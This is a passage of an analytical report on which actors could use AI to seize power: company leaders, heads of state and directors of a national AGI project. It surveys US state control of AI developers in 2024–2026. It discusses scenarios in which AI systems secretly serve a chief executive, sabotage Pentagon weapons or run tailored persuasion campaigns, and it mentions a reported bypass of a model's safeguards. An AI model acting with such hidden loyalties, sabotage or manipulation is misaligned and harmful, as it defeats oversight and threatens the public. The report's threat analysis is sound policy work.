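One reader objected in the comments that persuasion would not change politics enough. The reader argued that AI with merely superhuman political skill could subtly favour the chief executive and still raise the odds of a takeover at most tenfold, for example from one in 10,000 to about one in 1,000. The reader later accepted that the AI in the story is much more skilled than this, which made the story more plausible, but kept the objection for weaker AI.

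The scenario's author replied that social media and disinformation already shape many people's opinions, and that a campaign designed by a superintelligence and tailored to each person could be far more powerful. An earlier draft ended with a military coup, but the author dropped that ending after deciding that an AI able to defeat the human military would probably have a subtler way to win.

Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, describes four experiments on persuasion, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations about policy issues and giving to charity. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert humans, even when the experts chose their topics, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. The advantage came from producing more information faster. Experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

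These results only partly support the author's position. They measure what happens in a text conversation, while an election involves rival campaigns, party loyalties and voters who are barely paying attention. If the advantage comes from volume, it would also shrink if the other side had good AI too. In the scenario, the other side does have AI, but it comes from the same company and secretly works for the chief executive.

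*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes a related dispute between its author and a friend over whether society can defend itself. The friend thinks people adapt to new tricks and push back, whereas an attacker can break into software in a moment. The author answers that some historical figures did take over nations, so an AI that wanted power could pick promising people and help them do the same. But we remember those figures because they succeeded, and for each of them society stopped many other ambitious people.

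The objection is strongest against a company leader who relies on charm and clever messaging. OpenBrain's chief executive also has hidden influence over the government's main source of advice, and his AI has secretly left weaknesses in the Pentagon's weapons. He could fail to win over the public and still be very hard to remove, so the story depends much more on the AI's secret loyalty going unnoticed than on its skill at persuasion.

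### Whether a close race keeps leaders weak

The scenario gives OpenBrain a lead of three to six months. The real race looked closer than that at the start of 2026, and the project's later story about rival AIs put the competitors only one month behind. Benchmark scores can be used to estimate a lead in months. If the best score on a benchmark rises by 12 points a year, a company that leads by four points is about four months ahead, but the same four points amount to only two months once everyone improves twice as fast.

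A close race limits what a company's leader can do. A government that distrusts one developer can buy from another, and rivals with equally good AI would have a much better chance of finding a secret loyalty than the auditors in the scenario. The AI Futures Project accepts that one group would find it harder to act against government and society if several teams stayed close in capability.

Outsiders can usually test only the models that a company has released. A company's released models could be level with its rivals' while its private models are well ahead, and only the private lead gives its leaders exclusive access to its best models. Cheaper open-weight models trail the best released ones by some months, so they don't give outsiders comparable access either.

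Competition also pushes every company towards automated research. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI, and it will not slow down unilaterally. So the competition that limits each leader's power may also push all of them sooner into the stage where checks on that power are weakest. In the scenario, OpenBrain never made security a top priority because it feared that doing so would slow it down.

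A close race lowers the overall risk of a company taking power only if it reduces each leader's chance by enough to offset the larger number of leaders. If three companies share the lead and each has a third of the chance a lone leader would have, the chance that one of them succeeds is about the same as with a lone leader. The reduction might well be larger than that, since the rivals would be watching each other, but Davidson and colleagues still see a serious risk with several similarly capable companies.

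### When the danger peaks and what would end it

The risk from company leaders is probably highest when AI can do a developer's research with little help from staff but no one outside the company can yet see and overrule what happens there. At the end of 2026, this period does not seem to have begun, because the most important work still needs people. If Lifland and colleagues are right, it could begin in 2027.

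The period in which a company leader could seize power may be short. The same progress that makes the leader dangerous is likely to alarm the government, and in the chief-executive scenario only a few months pass between the two. The table of invented monthly chances spread the risk from a company leader evenly over 24 months, but putting most of it in the last few would be more realistic. A short period would also put pressure on a hesitant leader to act early and decide later, as OpenBrain's chief executive does.

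Strong controls inside companies could end the peak in risk from private developers even if they keep the lead. The AI Futures Project thinks a sufficiently concerned government should be able to stop insiders from making AI loyal to themselves, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing AI from developing bad goals of its own. The project wants tamper-proof oversight of every employee by the time AI can conceal its goals and shape its successors.

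Anthropic similarly recommends that any developer that reaches its automated-research threshold have controls that bind insiders "up to and including the company's CEO". But this is advice for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such advice unilaterally. Anthropic itself plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to look for worrying behaviour by insiders. That could catch a rogue engineer, but it is less clear what would happen if the monitoring found such behaviour by the chief executive. This is one reason it matters that outside assessors have begun working inside some companies.

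A government-coordinated slowdown would probably make a takeover by a chief executive less likely, because officials would be watching the companies' internal work. Losing the technical lead would also weaken a chief executive.

The state taking control may be the most likely end to the peak. The AI Futures Project mentions the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb and lost his security clearance once the government no longer needed him and he had begun to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons. A company leader could lose influence just as quickly. But if the leader had already given the AI a secret loyalty, the government would be taking over systems that still served someone else.

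## How a state can take control of AI developers

A government can direct much of what an AI developer does without owning it, by deciding who may buy the company's models, who may work on them and how much computing power the company gets. In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke (2024) call this gradual use of policy levers soft nationalization, as opposed to total nationalization, in which the state takes full ownership. A reader objected that the term hardly fits ordinary contracts and light oversight, and Cheng and Katzke largely agreed. It fits best once the government can get its way when the company would have decided differently.

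### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

Cheng and Katzke list thirteen sets of levers and give American precedents for many of them. The table ranks eight instruments roughly by strength, and most of its precedents come from their list.

| Instrument | What the state controls | American precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement terms | The government's own use of a model | Contracts with the software company Palantir |
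| Security vetting | Who works on sensitive models | Clearances at defence contractors |
| Export controls | Foreign access to chips, models and research | Cryptography in the 1950s |
| Licensing | Release, and sometimes development | Approval of new drugs |
| Compulsion under the Defense Production Act | What a company supplies, and who gets computing power | Heavy industry in the Korean War |
| Equity stakes | Board votes, or a veto over major decisions | General Motors, 2009 |
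| Merged state project | Development, staff and release together | The Manhattan Project |
| Outright taking with compensation | Ownership of the company | The railway company Conrail, 1976 |

Procurement terms are easy to use, but they lose their value quickly. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier developer, points out that a model obtained through a contract dispute would fall behind the frontier within a quarter. The company's training might make the next model refuse the same military requests, and changing the contract would not remove those refusals. The government would then have to make the company retrain the model, which means controlling development as well as use.

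Security vetting lets officials run background checks on researchers, monitor them and limit what they share. Officials could also steer talent towards favoured companies by exempting those companies from the requirements, which would make them more attractive places to work.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which governments usually apply to chips, to restrict access to a developer's models. To comply, a company that can't reliably tell foreign users from citizens might have to withdraw a model from everyone.

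Licensing goes further, since a regulator could require approval before a company releases a model or even before it starts a large training run.

The Defense Production Act is stronger still. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), it may let the president control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept national defence contracts. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at essentially every mental task.) By directing most of the country's computing power to one project, a president could in effect ban frontier training everywhere else without taking over any company. The law's reach is uncertain. The Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026, but jhallard doubts that existing law clearly allows the government to order a product that does not exist yet, such as a version of a model without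 its refusals.

A state's equity stake in an AI developer could be a minority holding, a "golden share" with a veto over major decisions, or a controlling majority. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* warns that a government that owns part of an AI company may be less willing to investigate it or challenge its anti-competitive conduct.

For power concentration, it matters whether an instrument only restrains a company or also gives officials capable AI. A licensing agency can keep a dangerous model off the market without giving the president any AI. Procurement, compulsion and a merged project do give officials powerful systems. Licensing can also help officials obtain AI indirectly, because a company that needs a new licence every few months has good reason to agree to their other requests.

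### A single project or piecemeal control

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the US government to react as it had to Covid-19, ignoring the danger for too long and then moving very fast. A frightening demonstration of AI's abilities might prompt it to act, or the discovery that China had infiltrated American developers. The leading companies would then merge, more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

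Cheng and Katzke replied that a single project was unlikely. The industry had attracted more than $1 trillion of private funding, and several of its companies were each worth over $1 trillion. Policymakers would also fear losing the competition among developers that kept the United States ahead of China. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, US intelligence learns in late 2029 that China has made a breakthrough in AI-controlled drone swarms. The US government responds by requiring security clearances, restricting exports of research, putting its representatives on company boards and issuing permits for advanced chips. It also makes developers devote substantial resources to military AI, but does not buy any of the companies.

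Aschenbrenner did not expect the state to literally own the developers either. He suggested a joint venture in which they would deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. The two forecasts differ mainly on whether the companies would stay separate, which matters for the ranking because separate companies can expose one another's misconduct and offer the government an alternative supplier.

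The idea of a national project reached Congress in November 2024 through the annual report of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body (accompanied by its *2024 Executive Summary*). According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the report's top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* describes a plan to give leading AI companies long-term contracts and funding, which would put it near the procurement end of the table, even though its name suggests a state laboratory.

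*America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report, gives espionage as the main reason for government involvement. It judges that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer, but adds that a national project would not be easy to set up and secure.

One reply to Aschenbrenner, *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, argues that armies depend on electricity and computing, yet governments remained customers of both. The comparison works if many suppliers sell similar AI, but less well if one company gets far ahead, since no electricity supplier ever had a product that could threaten the government's military superiority. Cheng and Katzke's reasons also assume that officials will weigh the commercial damage, but a government that believed superintelligence was months away might accept that damage.

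### The case for and against one Western project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that centralising Western AGI development into one project, rather than having several competing ones, would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. It stresses that this answer is very uncertain.

A single project would reduce racing between Western companies. It could also pool their computing power and extend the American lead over China, which would leave more time to slow down when the technology became most dangerous. But China might centralise in response, or try to hold the United States back, for example by blockading Taiwan. Pausing might also be politically harder for a project set up to beat China.

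The effect on security is just as uncertain. A national project would leave officials with fewer systems to protect and more resources for each, but it would also give thieves and saboteurs one obvious target. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rival states would sabotage any country's bid for AI dominance with covert cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. If they are right, a national project could provoke such attacks.

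The effect on power is clearer. A single project would have no Western rivals to find faults in its systems or push it to sell good AI to the public, so it could keep its best systems to itself. It would also be closer to the government, because a president has limited attention and would give one project more of it than any one of several.

A state could limit the damage by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and by legally barring the project from lobbying or investing in the media. Forethought doubts that such rules would last, since the project could ignore them once it was powerful enough. A company with rivals has to keep selling to survive, but a monopoly that gives others access only as a matter of policy can withdraw it when the policy changes.

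### What a takeover does to the ranking

Company leaders lose the most, because after a merger they no longer control their company's computing power, decide when to release a model or choose who has exclusive access to it. They might keep some influence if they had already planted a secret loyalty in a model, or if officials still relied on their AI for advice, as the council did in the Apex scenario.

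When a state takes control of AI developers, its head, who already commands the armed forces and civil service, gains access to frontier AI. One office can then have both the means and the opportunity to concentrate power. How much power a president gains depends on the form of control. A project that reports to the White House would add a great deal, while a licensing agency that answers to Congress would add little.

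The director of a merged project also becomes a candidate for concentrating power. Suppose the president chooses a former chief executive to run a single project of the kind Forethought describes. She allocates most of the country's frontier computing power, sees the test results first, and decides which employees may use the strongest models without restrictions. No domestic rival could search her systems for a secret loyalty, and secrecy rules stop most of her staff from speaking to journalists or Congress.

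The president could dismiss her, so her position is weaker than that of a founder who controls a company's votes. But the president would first have to know that something was wrong, and most of what the White House knows about the project comes from her. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a similar problem. It argues that if AI progress is fast enough, the first project to build AGI could hand power to political leaders, but that the project would choose whether to do so.

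The director and the president could also work together, with her supplying the AI and him the legal authority. Neither would need to deceive the other, and a president who wanted such a partner could appoint one. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials, noting that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project. Confirmation would help keep out an obviously unsuitable director, but senators would still need continuing access to the project to learn what she did afterwards.

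Whether a takeover lowers the overall risk depends on the sum of these changes. In the table of invented monthly chances, the company leader starts at 0.05% in the company-led stage, and the head of state rises from 0.01% to 0.06% when the state takes the lead. Even if a merger removed the company leader's chance completely, the head of state's increase would cancel the benefit, and any chance for the director would push the total above where it started. With better checks on the head of state and the director, the takeover could lower the total risk.

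### Whether public control brings better checks

Aschenbrenner argues that a chief executive with superintelligence and an automated workforce could plausibly overthrow the government, whereas elections, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained governments. He adds that the American armed forces could already seize power but don't, while AI companies' special governance structures collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

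This is a good argument against leaving superintelligence to company leaders. It is a weaker argument for a state project, because an AI workforce loyal only to the president would follow illegal orders that generals might refuse. Courts and legislatures would still matter, but they too depend on officials to carry out their decisions.

Schneier and Sanders (2026) make a different case for public ownership in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They want the state to step in if investors abandon the two companies. They think this is a real possibility because AI models are expensive to build, lose their value within months and face free competitors. Research would move to public agencies like the national laboratories, overseen by Congress, which already manages $200 billion of research and development. Computing centres would be run like water or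 electricity utilities, with local or regional ownership and strict regulation. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories.

Investors bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026, so the condition does not currently hold for that company. The proposal still shows that public ownership need not put everything under a president. Open models, regional data centres and congressional oversight would spread control far more widely than a secret project would. But a government that took over AI for national security would probably want secrecy, so it would be hard to keep the openness that makes this design safer.

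### Legal and practical limits

Outright state ownership is the least likely outcome. According to Claw Times, a news site, an analysis by The Atlantic concluded that a full seizure will "in all likelihood" not happen. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and the leading developers are together worth trillions of dollars.

Weaker measures also face legal obstacles. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think that courts would probably accept a licensing system for model releases, but that Congress would have to pass a law to create it. Even then, rule-making might be too slow to keep up with AI. Classifying research would be harder, because the First Amendment protects academic work and probably commercial research too. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The closest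 precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which made nuclear research secret.

The law makes it easier to control a trained model than the ideas behind it, many of which are in researchers' heads. In a fictional scenario, jhallard imagines the government forcing one developer to remove its model's refusals. Employees work a little less hard, and a few senior researchers resign. Investors see a political risk and stop funding the company, so the government guarantees its debts in return for board seats. Security clearances then divide the staff, customers leave, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

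The scenario rests on one person's experience, but Meta's difficulties give it some support. Meta hired top researchers from its rivals on pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, yet by early 2026 it still had not rejoined the leading American developers. Schneier and Sanders accept that some staff would leave, since they want to cut pay to civil-service levels and let anyone who objects go elsewhere. Departures would do the most damage if the state took over only one company, because its rivals could hire the people who left. If all the leading companies were merged, researchers who wanted to keep doing frontier work might have to go abroad, which the government could try to prevent.

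Automated research would weaken the staff's position. jhallard argues that a developer that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers may fall apart under pressure, while one with 15 executives and largely automated research would look more like an ordinary defence contractor. Governments know how to replace executives, so a patient government might wait until the researchers matter less.

A president who waited to take control of an AI developer until it no longer needed many of its staff would get a company that could run without the people most likely to resist. But waiting is risky, because the developer's chief executive could have their best chance to seize power at about the same time.

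## Whether control of American AI moved toward the state, 2024 to 2026

A government can control some of an AI developer's decisions without controlling others. Officials might be able to delay a model's release but have no say over what the company trains next, or set the terms for military use without owning any shares. Between August 2024 and December 2026, the US government tried most of the weaker means of controlling AI developers and threatened to use a stronger one, so we can check which kinds of control it gained.

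### Testing by agreement

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, work with the companies on measuring risks, and suggest safety improvements. The announced terms did not give it the power to delay a release or require changes.

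The government gained information but no control. Information still matters, because officials who can test a model themselves depend less on what its developer tells them. The council in the fictional Apex scenario lost its power largely because it could not test models itself.

In January 2025 President Trump repealed President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the agreements had built on. This removed little regulation. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, counts only two main categories of rules for AI and cloud companies in Biden's order. The testing programme survived the change of president, so the state kept its voluntary access to models while giving up some formal requirements. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which later renegotiated the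 agreements to fit the new administration's priorities.

The administration was much more willing to take ownership stakes in other industries. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimates that the government holds stakes in about 20 private companies, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. The companies include the chipmaker Intel and the mining company MP Materials, and some of the stakes are "golden shares". None of the companies Lichtenberg names is a leading frontier developer. But because the government already owns part of Intel, a president can propose that it own part of OpenAI without sounding outlandish.

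### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

The first open fight over control was about military use. The most detailed account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out mostly undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, as Anthropic could not directly see how the military used the model and had no technical means of enforcing them. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a danger at first, and while they were in force it granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months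 of vetting.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms into all its contracts for AI services.

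On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He threatened to have the Pentagon either label the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first would treat the company as a danger to national security and the second would treat it as essential to national security. Anthropic refused. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, and he formally labelled it a supply chain risk on 3 March.

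The ban on dealing with contractors threatened Anthropic far more than the lost contract did. Spread over two years, the $200 million contract was worth about $25 million a quarter, less than 0.2% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and the government did not rebut this. A state that buys little from a company can still threaten the whole company if it can scare away other customers.

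Only Anthropic refused the Pentagon's standard, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems the day after the government moved against Anthropic. By March the Pentagon had the terms it wanted from its other suppliers. Anthropic's leaders kept control over their terms but lost the Pentagon as a customer.

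### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had based the label on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. On 9 March it sued in Judge Lin's court in California and petitioned the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the supply-chain-risk label under the other statute. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets vital AI during a war. But the court agreed to hear the case quickly because Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. In the meantime the company could not enter new defence contracts but could keep working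 for other agencies.

Lin's final ruling, on 27 August, was almost entirely in Anthropic's favour. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a proper chance to respond, and gone beyond what the statute allows. The government first argued that Anthropic had a back door into its deployed models. It later backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The day after the Pentagon finalised the label, the official who had written the case for it emailed Anthropic to suggest that a new contract was very close.

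Lin, however, left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers and to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. She also rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his authority.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other label by two votes to one. The main question was whether a company can be a supply chain risk without intending harm. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, explains the disagreement. The statute covers the risk that someone will sabotage or "manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and similar actors in mind, but the majority held that the relevant verbs do not require a bad motive.

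Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce limits that the department finds unreasonable.

The government's best argument was about future models. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, pointed out that the military would soon need a newer model, and that AI changes completely within months. Good behaviour by today's Claude does not settle how its successor will behave. Armed forces that rely on a private company's AI therefore have reason to ask what its leaders might build into the next version, which is close to the worry about secret loyalties. But the government had no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a model, and Anthropic's lawyer replied that a distrustful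 customer could stop buying.

The two prohibitions would also have limited what a head of state could do with Claude. Surveillance of the public and weapons that fire without human involvement are among the most useful tools for someone trying to hold power unlawfully. A clause allowing all lawful uses leaves the limits to the law, and so to whoever interprets it inside the government. Taken on its own, the Pentagon's victory over suppliers raised the risk from a president while slightly lowering the risk from company leaders.

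The D.C. Circuit's ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) expects the full court to take it, because the court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). President Trump appointed two of the panel's three judges, and the full court's membership is more varied. Lin's ruling will probably be appealed too.

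### Who decides when a model comes out

While these cases were under way, the administration was expanding its role in AI model releases. On 5 May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none, officials from across the government can take part, and some of the testing can be classified.

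These agreements covered the developers of all the strongest American models, but they were still voluntary and did not let officials stop a release. They gave some officials access to less restricted systems than the public would see, so the state gained a little of the access that had been exclusive to the companies.

The next step was an executive order, which the administration argued about for weeks. The issue had become urgent in April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. On 21 May, President Trump refused to sign an early version because he didn't want it to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. That draft would have let the government use a new model for up to 90 days before other outside partners got it, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence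 Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes how the order's process should work. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American signals intelligence agency, uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may then give the government early access. After that, the developer releases the model to "trusted partners", which it and the government choose together, and only later to everyone else.

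The order expressly rules out any reading that would create a mandatory licence. Levi and colleagues, lawyers who advise companies, still warned that developers who stayed out might find it harder to win government contracts or be chosen as trusted partners. The companies formally kept full control over release, but in practice the government now helped decide who gets a model first.

Ten days later the government showed it could also act without a company's consent. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and had given selected organisations Mythos 5, a version without the safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar non-Americans from both models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were citizens, so it suspended access for everyone.

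According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Amazon had reportedly found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and have it search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said other public models gave just as much help. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic worked with officials on a better system for blocking such attempts, and Fable returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model. He reportedly added in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to collaborate on future releases.

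This was a real change in control over release. For 19 days, a decision by officials kept a leading American model from the American public, even though the directive covered only foreigners. The decision also changed the model's safeguards, which are a small part of development.

Within two weeks, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. OpenAI complied and began a limited preview on 26 June, but said it didn't want such a process to become the long-term default. CAISI ran more tests, OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

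A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, which suggests that fear was not the only reason it cooperated. The source also said the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 was about as capable as Mythos, not because officials had decided to be tougher in general.

In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, and declined to publish it. OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first the company had rated "critical" for hacking ability, and it went through the review before release. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, chief executive Sam Altman stresses that the review was voluntary and adds, "But we of course did it." In a little over two months, the government had moved from an emergency ban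 to a review that a leading developer treated as routine.

### Licensing in all but name?

The Center for American Progress argues that these steps add up to a licensing system that Congress never authorised. The executive branch now sets the standards for powerful models, influences who gets them early and in effect decides when the public may have them. On this view, participation is voluntary only in name, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic in June.

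The think tank worries most about secrecy combined with this much discretion. It imagines an administration making only one political party a trusted partner before an election, or holding back one company's model while clearing that of a rival in which the president's family has invested. It also fears secret demands about what models may say. It has no evidence that any of this has happened, and it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But outsiders would struggle to detect such abuses under unpublished rules.

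The White House rejects this description. After reports that it had approved GPT-5.6, an official told Axios (*Scoop*) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official also pointed to the clause in the June order that rules out licensing.

The denial is accurate about that order, which contains no penalties for companies that stay out. But the denial is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's statement a week earlier that the government had approved Fable 5. It also leaves out export controls, which did not depend on Anthropic's agreement and which the government could use again.

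If the White House is right, a developer could refuse a review and release its model anyway without consequences. Its critics' view implies that the company would soon face an export directive, a lost contract or something similar. No leading developer is known to have tried this since June, so neither claim has been clearly tested, and the developers' behaviour suggests that they would rather not test them.

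For a ranking of actors, who holds the discretion may matter more than whether the word "licensing" fits. Under an ordinary licensing law, a company can read the standard, ask for reasons and appeal against a refusal, and the regulator answers to Congress. The present arrangement gives officials in the White House, the Commerce Department and the NSA much of the same leverage with few of those limits. As argued in earlier sections, a licensing agency under Congress would add little to a president's power, but the present arrangement adds more.

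This power has been modest so far. The two documented delays lasted 13 and 19 days, and the companies eventually released the models widely. A 30-day head start gives officials only a brief advantage at today's pace of progress, though it would matter much more if automated research sped up that progress.

### Proposals for public ownership

In the summer of 2026 politicians and at least one chief executive began to openly discuss public ownership of AI companies. On 2 June Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI firms, paid in shares. A public fund would hold the shares and give ordinary Americans dividends, votes and seats on the companies' boards.

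Three days later President Trump said the government might take direct stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. He called the idea of making the public a partner "a beautiful thing".

Lichtenberg reports that Altman had been privately suggesting a government stake to officials well before Sanders spoke up. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) notes that in early July the Financial Times put the proposed stake at 5% of each leading developer's equity. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake at that point, according to a source cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

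David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, objected that nationalisation would speed up a fusion of corporate and state power that was already happening. Lichtenberg notes that the government would be buying into companies that mostly lose money. OpenAI's own documents projected losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029, so a stake could turn into a bailout.

The proposals would affect control differently. A 5% holding of ordinary shares would give officials a financial interest in a company's success but very few votes, and at Anthropic the co-founders' majority would outweigh them. A golden share could be much smaller and still give the government more control, because it carries a veto. Sanders's fund could have real power over the companies, and its effect on power concentration would depend on who cast its votes. An independent board elected by the public would spread power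 out, while managers the president could dismiss would give the White House influence over every leading developer.

None of these proposals appears to have been carried out by early December 2026. Sanders's bill has not become law, and neither the administration nor any leading developer has announced a transfer of shares.

### How far each kind of control moved

Control over model releases moved furthest toward the state. In 2024 officials could look at a model and offer advice. By the autumn of 2026 they had forced one leading model off the market, delayed another and reviewed a third, and developers had begun to account for them in their plans. The arrangement rests on executive decisions and the companies' cooperation, so a new president could drop it as quickly as President Trump dropped Biden's order, or make it stricter without asking Congress.

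The state also gained control over military use of AI, though less securely. The Pentagon got its preferred terms from every major supplier except one, and an appeals court let it exclude that one. It never used the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply a model without restrictions, so it has shown that it can replace an unwilling supplier but not that it can compel one. If the full D.C. Circuit sides with Anthropic, or higher courts uphold Judge Lin's ruling, companies will face much milder consequences for refusing military terms.

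Control of AI development has barely moved toward the state. The June order deals with release, and companies still choose what to train, how to divide their computing power and how much of their research to automate. When Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its own threshold for automated research, it did not need anyone's permission to continue. The main exception is safeguards, where the government's objections led to a better system for blocking misuse of Fable. Officials could extend this influence by refusing to clear models until companies change how they train them, but there is no public evidence that they have done so.

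Private investors continued to own the frontier developers, and in one respect the companies became more independent of the state. Anthropic's stock offering in November 2026, the largest on record, raised capital without government money. But its shareholders can now sell within minutes of hearing about an export directive, so officials may be able to put pressure on the company just by hinting at one.

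## Why China's sequence may differ from the American one

American officials gained influence over model releases in 2026, after models from private companies alarmed them. In China, the Communist Party had authority over companies long before any of them had a model worth controlling. If political control always comes first there, the head of a Chinese AI company does not top the ranking of likely power concentrators at any stage.

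This claim is mostly right about whether a company can defy the state, but less convincing about who decides what the company builds. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in mid-2026, calls the Chinese approach "state steering". Beijing has so many ways to direct private companies that it has little need to seize them. On this view, China is further from formal nationalisation than many American analysts assume, but its government directs developers more than the American government does.

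### The levers the state already holds

Chinese company law provides for Communist Party organisations inside companies, including private ones. The party can use them to pass on instructions and monitor managers, though outsiders know little about their influence on technical work at AI developers. Special management shares, which are stakes of about 1% that usually come with a board seat or a veto, give the state a more formal say. State-backed funds took such stakes in a subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in 2021 and in a media subsidiary of the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba in 2023. The stakes were probably meant to influence what the public reads and watches more than how the companies build AI.

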